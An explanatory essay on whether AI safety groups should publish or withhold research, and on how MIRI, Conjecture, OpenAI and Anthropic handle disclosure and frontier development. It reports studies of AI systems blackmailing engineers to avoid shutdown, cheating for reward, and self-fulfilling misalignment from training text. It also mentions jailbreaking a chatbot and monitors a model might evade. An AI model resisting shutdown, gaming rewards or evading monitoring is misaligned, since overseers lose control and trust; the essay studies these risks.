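# Sharing or withholding AI safety research, and how a safety-focused organisation should act as a frontier developer

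## The two decisions and the organisations that face them

Organisations that work on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe have to decide whether to publish their findings, share them with a few chosen parties, or keep them private. Some of these organisations also build powerful AI systems. They have to decide when to train a new system, and whether to release it, delay it or stop, knowing that less careful competitors may carry on. People in the field have argued about both decisions since at least 2018, when one research institute made most of its research private and a leading AI laboratory announced that it expected to publish less.

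Suppose a company is about six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its safety team finds a training method that makes language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and programming assistants, easier to correct. When an engineer points out that a model trained this way has misunderstood a job, it changes course instead of pressing on or covering up the mistake. The model also finishes more long programming jobs than its predecessor, probably because a system that accepts correction wastes less work. Because the safety and performance gains come from the same method, the company cannot share one without the other.

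The company has to decide whom to tell about the method. If it publishes, every developer can make its models easier to correct, including developers who would never have done the research. They also get the extra performance, and the six months may shrink to three. If the company keeps the method secret, rivals go on building models that resist correction, and no outside researcher can check whether the method works as well as the team believes. The company could instead show the method only to two careful rivals and a government testing body, and hope that nobody leaks it.

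The company must also decide what to do about its next model. The new method should make that model safer than it would otherwise have been, but the model will also be more powerful, and so more dangerous if the method fails in larger systems. The company could use part of its six-month lead for extra testing. It could also decline to train the model, in which case a rival without the method may reach the same level half a year later. If the company has just published the method, it has less time for testing.

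The case closely resembles a real one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. RLHF made models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that people in AI safety often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic's answer was that it was, because several later safety methods would have been impossible without it. That is a fair point about the method's usefulness, but it doesn't settle how much the same work sped up everyone else.

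### The basic terms

The company in the example is a frontier developer, an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Its safety team does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Anthropic classes work on more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research. It divides alignment work into developing training methods and testing whether they succeed. The trouble in the example comes from developing these methods, since a method that makes a model more helpful and reliable often makes it more valuable too.

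A dual-use result is a finding that helps both safety work and the building of more powerful or more harmful systems. Researchers often cannot tell in advance whether a result is dual-use. In 2018 MIRI, a research institute, illustrated the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through a calculation to show how large the error can be. It does not make the calculation faster, and an alignment finding of that sort would be safe to spread. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and it could take five or ten years to find out which.

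An information hazard, or "infohazard", is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) notes that people use the short form both for information that harms the person who hears it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. Only the second sense matters here. Information can be hazardous even without technical instructions. Conjecture counted even the news of its interest in an already published technique for faster training, because such news draws other people's attention to the technique. On that view, the company in the example spreads hazardous information merely by announcing that its safety work has improved performance.

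A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to build an equally capable system. Outsiders can only guess at it, because public rankings cover only released models, and a developer may have a better one it hasn't released. The top place in those rankings can also change within a week while the underlying lead hardly changes.

Action risk is the risk that a developer causes a catastrophe with its own system. Inaction risk is the risk that someone else causes a catastrophe that the developer could have helped to prevent by acting. Suppose, for example, that training and using the next model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that a rival's system would carry a 5% chance if the company stood aside. Suppose the company could reduce that 5% to 3% by building first and showing everyone how to test such systems. The inaction risk is then two percentage points and the action risk is one,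 so building carries less risk. If the action risk were 3% instead, waiting would carry less risk. Nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the people making the estimate usually work for the company that would like to build. Building may also speed up the rival and make its system more dangerous than the assumed 5%.

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a developer's system poses, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to what other developers' systems already pose. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attacker will use a company's model to cause a catastrophe, and that in nine cases out of ten the attacker could have done the same with a rival's model. The absolute risk is 2% and the marginal risk is 0.2%. Counting only the marginal risk makes some sense for misuse, where one tool can replace another. It makes much less sense for a model that escapes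 its developer's control, because other companies' models do nothing to undo the escape. And if several companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk because the others exist, even though the world still faces the full 2%.

### Four organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers were working on the theoretical foundations of alignment in 2018. That year it decided to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data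 about the consequences.

Conjecture is a start-up that works on alignment. It expected some of its staff to accidentally discover ways of making AI more powerful in that work, so it wrote rules on who may know what. It published the rules in July 2022, and one reason it gave was that outsiders could then hold the company to them.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit with a strong tradition of openness. In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence on how the technology affects society. Financial pressure later changed its position. Fortune (2026) recounts that in late 2024 OpenAI took $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the sum into debt unless the company restructured along more conventional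 for-profit lines. It also became more closed in ways that had little to do with dangerous research. OODA Loop's *OpenAI quietly scrapped a promise to disclose key documents to the public* reports that the company refused to give WIRED magazine governing documents it had long promised to show any member of the public, and that its spokesman cited industry standards.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its founders included people who had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and they started the company because they believed that some safety research is possible only on frontier systems. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research, and that in 2022 it had used the first version of Claude for safety work before offering it to the public. It has since become one of the leading developers and has sold shares on the stock market. Some critics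 think this broke an understanding. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models.

### Frontier systems in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic says the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system from an empty folder. Hindustan Times reports this claim without an outside check in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2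 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### How each decision changes the other

A research group that builds no frontier models can do harm mainly through what it reveals. If it withholds a finding, the likely harm is that others lack something useful, which may be serious but is seldom a catastrophe that the group caused. A frontier developer can cause a catastrophe even if it publishes nothing, because its system can do damage by itself or when an attacker uses it.

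It also holds secrets worth stealing, most obviously the model, which is valuable as a product and increasingly as a research tool. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier systems, ran a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task, and its measure of success, running time, suits AI models well. If similar results hold more widely, someone who steals a developer's newest model can also use it to build the next one faster. Descriptions of a company's defences are sensitive too, and the public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety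 Roadmap* omits some details to avoid informing attackers.

Finally, a frontier developer knows things about danger that the public does not. For example, between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix problems. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the tests may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check.

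Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this estimate from its released models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the company had finished training three models between July and October that it had not released. METR could count these models, so its calculation from test scores put the acceleration at 1.9 times, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

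Anthropic then had to decide how much of the evidence METR could publish, and it cut most of what METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the choice in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off.

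Here the disclosure decision is hard to separate from the building decision. Withholding the details protects Anthropic's lead, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on how the company uses the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for the whole industry to slow down while METR's review was still under way. Keeping the details from hastier rivals is a reasonable precaution if Anthropic uses the extra months for testing and safeguards. The safety argument for secrecy is much weaker if it uses them to train its next model sooner, though the commercial argument remains. Readers of the redacted assessment have no good way to tell which it is doing.

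## How published safety research can lower or raise risk

A safety team that publishes a finding can't choose its readers. Other safety researchers may build on the work, and developers may adopt it as a safeguard. Capabilities researchers may use it to make AI more powerful, and people who want to misuse AI may learn from it. Companies will probably also train later models on the text, which can change how those models behave or give away the answers to tests that people use to judge them. Whether publication lowers or raises risk depends on the size of each of these five effects.

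### Safety researchers and developers

The main argument for publishing is that safety researchers and developers can put a finding to good use. In early 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported that small language models behaved better if their training data included extra text about well-behaved AI systems. The team released its models, the text and its test questions. By March, OpenAI researchers had tried the same text on a model of their own, and *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that the benefit mostly disappeared in realistic tests. In September, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea on models with up to 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that a little contrary data later in training could undo the effect.

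So within a year, a developer could read three sets of results and know not to rely on this safeguard alone. If the first team had kept its finding private, only its own members could have found the weakness, and they couldn't afford to repeat even their own training runs.

Secrecy elsewhere still limited what the later researchers could learn. Baines and colleagues worked from public descriptions of the technique and warn that the leading companies may do it differently. A company can therefore reply that its version works better, and outsiders cannot check.

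A published safeguard lowers risk only if developers use it. That depends partly on the "safety tax", the performance or effort that a developer gives up for safety. Tice and colleagues proposed a method with a low safety tax. Their models lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven standard tests, and a developer only has to add documents to the data it already uses. Many safeguards have a higher tax. A company in a race will most readily adopt safeguards that also improve its product, as happened with RLHF, but those are also the findings most likely to help everyone build more powerful systems.

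Developers can also trust a safeguard too much. If a company cuts back its other precautions because of a published method, and the method then fails in larger models, the publication has raised risk.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Some safety findings do not help capabilities research. MIRI's example was interval arithmetic. If a measurement lies between 3.9 and 4.1, the method shows that its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03, but nobody can use it to speed up the huge matrix multiplications that AI models depend on. MIRI thought that an alignment result like this should be shared as widely as possible, including with the capabilities researchers who could build it into their systems.

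MIRI's opposite example was probability theory, which later helped people invent machine learning. Early probability theorists could hardly have foreseen this, and they couldn't have prevented it by leaving out a dangerous paragraph, because the theory itself was the useful part.

MIRI hoped to find a clear theory of how to build a powerful system that pursues the goals its designers intend. With such a theory, researchers would understand much better what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and other people could use that understanding to build systems that pursue goals more effectively. Researchers can't easily tell in advance whether a result is dangerous in this way, because the danger lies in later ideas that the result makes possible, and predicting those ideas in any detail would more or less require thinking of them first. This was one reason MIRI preferred long delays before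 releasing its work.

The analogies show that theory can have unexpected uses, but not how often alignment research has them. In 2023 researchers debated the same risk in interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained model produces its answers. Knowing which parts of the model are responsible may help a safety team find dangerous behaviour, but it may also help an engineer design a faster model. RLHF is better evidence than either analogy because it is a real case.

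### Weighing safety against speed

Suppose safety researchers need another 60 months to learn how to make a very powerful AI system safe, and someone will build such a system in 48 months. Safety research will be 12 months late. Now suppose a team finds something that would save safety researchers 4 months and bring the powerful system 1 month closer. If the team publishes, 56 months of safety work remain and there are 47 months to do it in. The shortfall drops to 9 months, so publishing helps. A different result might save safety researchers 1 month and bring the powerful system 2 months closer. Publishing that result would leave 59 months of work and 46 months to do it in, so the shortfall would grow to 13 months.

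In general, if a result saves *s* months of safety work and brings powerful AI *c* months closer, the shortfall becomes 12 − *s* + *c* months. Publishing reduces the shortfall when *s* is larger than *c*.

Safety research can pass this test more easily than it may appear, because far more people work on capabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, and a finding saves each group 1,000 person-months of work. The finding advances safety research by a month and brings powerful AI closer by a fiftieth of a month. Most small, practical findings probably have roughly this effect. The worrying exceptions are deep ideas like probability theory, which can save a large field years of work.

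Withholding a result helps only if nobody else finds it. In the example, the harmful result raises the shortfall from 12 months to 13. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others will discover and publish it early enough to have the same effect. If the team stays silent, the expected shortfall is 80% of 13 plus 20% of 12, which is 12.8 months. Secrecy therefore reduces the expected shortfall by a fifth of a month, or about six days, instead of a whole month. It still causes just as much lost feedback and duplicated work. MIRI accepted that waiting makes rediscovery more likely and leaves others less time to build on a result.

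Withholding a result can even do more harm than publishing it. Capabilities researchers are numerous and well funded, so suppose they are 90% likely to find the part that is useful to them, while safety researchers are only 30% likely to find theirs. If the team withholds the result, powerful AI still arrives 1.8 months sooner on average, but safety researchers save only 0.3 months. The expected shortfall is then 13.5 months, compared with 13 if the team publishes. Either outcome is worse than if nobody had discovered the result.

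In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that researchers should not justify publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five groups find the same dangerous result, and each publishes because it expects the other four to do so. The result becomes public even though the five could have kept it secret together. This is a good argument for a shared rule, but it is less useful to a group whose rivals publish everything, because that group's silence won't change what the rivals do.

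This calculation is much simpler than the real situation. Nobody knows either date, and there may be no single day on which safety research is finished. Someone who is very unsure of both dates should care about the chance that safety research finishes first, and a change of one month barely affects that chance. If powerful AI is 48 months away, a theory that takes five years to produce faster training methods will come too late to speed up its arrival. MIRI similarly noted that its worry about capabilities mattered less if powerful AI was close. The calculation also depends on developers using whatever safety researchers discover.

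### People who want to do harm

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, which is not included in the example's count of months. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions at first because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It described the gradual release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for warning a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

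OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released it, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University made and published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too much from computer security, where openness works unusually well.

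Their framework compares how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have got it anyway, either by discovering it or by hearing it from one another. It also depends on whether they can use it, which requires them to notice the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Even knowledge about defence can help attackers, since the design of a forgery detector also reveals what a better forgery must avoid.

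Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded government laboratory may not need the paper, and a novice may not be able to follow it. The size of the zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had almost reached it. Code helps people with less skill, and a fully trained model helps people who can't pay to train one.

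Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, said in 2018 that there is reason to suppress a result when few people could make the discovery but almost anyone could use it, as reported in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued instead in the same article that researchers should publish potentially harmful work but also discuss technologies or policies that could reduce the harm.

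Hecht's advice works best where a good defence exists. Publication helps defenders if it tells them something they didn't know and could not easily have found, and if it brings more people to work on a solution. A solution also has to be possible, and somebody has to get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway. There is therefore a reasonable case for telling the public about a flaw once the software's maker has had time to respond.

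Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, and building owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Disclosure was normal in the researcher's field, computer security, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are even harder to defend against. Publishing the design for a uranium centrifuge would bring someone closer to having a bomb without helping anyone build a better bunker.

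Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to defend against because AI can imitate people. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. General warnings about fake voices might only make people distrust real calls.

Automatic detection has problems too. The Grover team found that after a detector had removed the fake articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch unless it had many new examples to learn from. A system for detecting fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. The main defenders are sometimes large technology companies whose many AI researchers could often discover the relevant facts without help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse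 in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

Their framework may often favour publishing safety research more than AI research in general. Suppose someone finds a way to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. The company that runs the chatbot can change the model once for all its users, so it makes sense to warn the company first and publish later. This approach fails if the weakness comes from the way all such models learn, because there may be no good fix. It also fails for models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't repair every copy. Publishing the same kind of weakness could therefore be fairly safe for one company's online service but dangerous for a freely available model.

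Tice and colleagues considered the risk that someone could use their method to train a model on bad values, but thought it was modest because there were simpler ways to do that. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this is a case where attackers already had what they needed.

The framework leaves out the wider benefits of open science and deals with accidents only in an appendix. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a typology of the harms that knowledge can do, when they observe that many harms from technology are unintended. This matters a great deal for powerful AI, because a careless developer with good intentions could misapply a published method and cause a disaster. Shevlane and Dafoe also cite Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) when they point out that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories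 are working on. An organisation that withholds its results for safety reasons also becomes harder to hold to account.

### Later models that train on the text

Companies train language models on internet text, including safety papers, news stories about those papers and science fiction. If much of this text describes AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, a model might learn to associate AI systems with such behaviour and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, publishing a vivid warning could make the behaviour it describes slightly more likely.

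Tice and colleagues tested the idea by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, far smaller than the leading systems. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the main training data. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as invented research papers, news articles and stories. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

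The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Some scenarios resembled those in the artificial documents, while others covered different situations to test whether the effects spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

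| Training text | Questions like the added documents | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. On the separate questions, the stories of misbehaviour made no difference. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so this result doesn't show how much safety papers contributed. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

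Before release, companies put raw models like these through post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations and from comparisons between better and worse answers. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Perhaps a behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has already been trained on clear descriptions of it. In other runs, however, some of the harm lasted through post-training. The team trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

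OpenAI used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its own reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three further in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect. On questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, the first copy behaved best and the second worst, as expected, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study.

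In conversational tests, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them, even when the documents described bad behaviour. In tests where the model had to act on its own, such as impossible programming tasks that encouraged cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly. The OpenAI researchers suggest that both kinds of document may help a model recognise misbehaviour during later training, though they say they have no good explanation.

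Baines and colleagues' experiment helps explain why later training matters so much. They invented a world in which a model sends out trading ships. In one version, their documents taught the model to follow a charter of rules even when this cost money. They then gave it 8,192 practice tasks in which the most profitable choice always followed the charter. In tests where profit and the charter conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

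In a repeat of the experiment, replacing 2% of the practice tasks with ones that favoured profit over the charter lowered the figure to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. The documents were not about misaligned AI, so this is only indirect evidence. But if a few practical examples can overcome so many descriptions of good behaviour, they can probably overcome descriptions of bad behaviour too.

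Internet text about AI seems to affect a model's behaviour more where later training leaves a gap. In fictional tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened largely because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests required it to use software tools, so it fell back on what it had learned about AI from internet text. In one test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%.

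Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction probably gave the model its expectations, but an experiment that adds good stories can't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Press coverage, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), made this sound simpler than it was.

Other experiments confirm that explanatory text can change what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they had seen beforehand. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at Anthropic with a model that had learned to cheat for reward and then begun to misbehave in other ways. When researchers added documents that separated cheating from being bad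 in general, the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

None of these experiments gives safety researchers much reason to stop writing about dangerous AI, and science fiction about it would remain in the training data even if they did. A developer worried about the effect can add good examples to its own data, which worked much better in Tice and colleagues' experiment than removing text about AI. A few kinds of detail may still deserve more care, such as how developers watch for misbehaviour, because a later model could learn from them how to avoid being caught.

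### Tests that leak into training data

The evidence that publication can spoil a test is stronger. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model has to repair a real fault, and hidden checks determine whether the repair works. The projects and their solutions are on the internet, where companies gather training data.

In February 2026, OpenAI looked for signs that models had seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified by having one of its models question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Gemini did so for one task from only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting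 scores on the test because improvements increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The company did not estimate how much this had inflated scores overall.

SWE-bench Verified measures programming skill, which also matters for safety. OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that it used the ability to complete programming tasks independently to help judge how dangerous a model might be if it acted on its own. A model that has memorised the answers will seem more capable than it is, so a developer may take unnecessary precautions, which waste effort but are unlikely to cause a disaster.

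Leaked tests of good behaviour are more dangerous, because a model that has learned to pass them will seem safer than it is. Anthropic saw something similar when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios that resembled its blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations very different from the training scenarios. Anthropic had done this training deliberately and knew not to trust the score, but a developer may not notice if a published test gets into the training data by accident. For their main experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

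Researchers can often avoid this problem without keeping their findings secret. They can describe a test's results and put the questions behind a password. They can also mark each file with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can use to filter the file out of their training data, though this works only if developers look for it.

If a developer keeps its safety tests private, outsiders have to take its word that the tests work. When OpenAI examined 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that a model often failed, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct repairs. It advised developers to switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, but by July it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. Outsiders can look for such faults when a test is public.

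## How organisations decide what to publish

When a team finds something risky, someone has to decide whether publishing it would do harm, who may hear about it in the meantime, who has the authority to release it, and what would justify releasing it. Procedures matter most when nobody can predict a finding's effects, because people then tend to do whatever the rules make easiest.

### Secrecy by default at MIRI

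MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI calls this research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nobody has to show that a finding is dangerous to keep it private. In most of machine learning, researchers publish by default, and one who wanted to withhold a paper would have to explain why.

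The rule mainly covered a research programme that MIRI had begun the year before. Today's AI models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's parameters to reduce its errors. This works well, but people struggle to follow the reasoning of the systems it produces. MIRI wanted to find another way to build capable systems, one that people could understand and direct from the start, and its staff wrote software to test their ideas.

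Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, worried about helping capabilities research, but he also thought secrecy would help his colleagues think. Many of them knew that an idea about alignment might help capabilities years later, so they avoided whole lines of thought they hadn't yet checked. MIRI tried holding closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group without a long and irritating procedure. Researchers reported thinking more freely there. Under the 2018 rule, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and examine its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it.

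Soares didn't think outsiders would lose much by not seeing MIRI's current work. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Soares compared MIRI's current work to Faraday's notes, and thought most scientists could wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI was in a hurry.

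These arguments about free thinking and saved time would apply even if the research were harmless. MIRI's rule was therefore both a safety measure and a way of working, so it makes sense to judge it partly by how well the research went.

MIRI expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers would be harder, because fewer of them would have collaborated with MIRI beforehand. Visitors and researchers elsewhere would give it less feedback, and donors would see less of the work they were paying for. People outside MIRI working on the same problems would be unable to build on its ideas. Soares expected most of these drawbacks to occur in full, but still thought the research would go faster overall.

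MIRI made an exception for Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI. He and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. He was studying how to make sure that a trained model pursues the goal its developers trained it for, and he thought this required collaboration with the rest of the field. He still planned to check each result for possible harm, but he would try to publish if he found no meaningful risk, whereas a colleague under the ordinary rule would need a positive reason to publish.

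### Labels and access lists at Conjecture

Conjecture's rules deal mainly with leaks. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. That drops to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would get out, so it tries to limit how many people know each one.

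Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public. Members may discuss a secret project only with named individuals, and a private project only with people in certain groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another safety organisation. They may discuss a public project with anyone. Conjecture prefers to label whole projects because single ideas are very hard to keep track of.

Suppose an engineer at Conjecture is studying how language models store facts and thinks of an experiment that might also reveal a faster way to train them. The engineer takes the idea to the project's leader or to the "infohazard coordinator", who in 2022 was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. The leader and the coordinator work out what the new project would cover, what people have already written about it, who knows about it and who needs to know. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy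 has to justify a refusal. If the project becomes secret, its members draw up an access document that lists everyone who knows about it and any details they may share more widely. They move their files to a folder that only they can open and, where possible, talk about the work instead of writing about it.

If the engineer later wants to bring in a colleague, the other members must hear about it first and have a chance to object. The coordinator settles any disagreement and can veto the newcomer even if all the members approve. Every member and the coordinator must agree before the project can be relabelled as private. A private project can be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering several well-known alignment researchers as these outsiders, including Hubinger and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

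The rules specify precisely who must agree, but give much less guidance on how those people should decide. Conjecture lists examples of dangerous information, such as code that trains networks faster, and planned to write better guidelines for choosing a label once it had tried the system for some months. In the meantime, much depended on Leahy, who knew every secret and judged whether a leak was deliberate. Anyone who leaked a secret deliberately would lose their job. As a safeguard, everyone who knew the secret could see how Leahy reached his verdict. If he was the suspect, another named executive would judge him.

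Some early readers of the policy worried that a busy coordinator would hold up every project that needed a decision. Conjecture was more worried about the strain on its staff, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mainly with one another and would normally have talked about their work. A lonely or stressed employee is more likely to reveal a secret by accident, so two employees volunteered to listen to people's concerns.

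Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter, but the published text dates from July 2022, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the company still works this way. That makes it harder to use the policy to hold Conjecture to account, which was one reason for publishing it.

### Case-by-case decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. It has published much less about this procedure than Conjecture has about its own.

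Case-by-case decisions suit a company whose work ranges from harmless tests to valuable training methods. Anthropic can publish an experiment in which its model blackmails someone and withhold a more efficient way to train that model. But the people who decide work for a company that benefits commercially from keeping its training methods secret, and outsiders can't see how much this affects their decisions. Anthropic still makes this kind of judgement. It cut parts of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the cuts had both a safety reason and a commercial one.

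### Review boards, questionnaires and delayed credit

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security researchers handle dangerous knowledge, and proposed procedures that any AI company could adopt. One was a review board with at least one member each from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read each paper's abstract, skim the relevant parts and let most papers through. They would read the others in full, think about the long-term consequences and advise the company's leaders. They could recommend publishing the paper, withholding it, or removing details such as how the team trained a model.

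This would not take up much of the safety teams' time. Companies were publishing so few relevant papers that Wasil and colleagues expected only 3 to 10 decisions to need a full review. Google DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, but Wasil and colleagues wanted a board that concentrated on catastrophes. They left each company to decide whether the board's advice would be binding, and leaders can ignore advice that isn't. Board members may also fear for their careers if they oppose a paper that their bosses are excited about.

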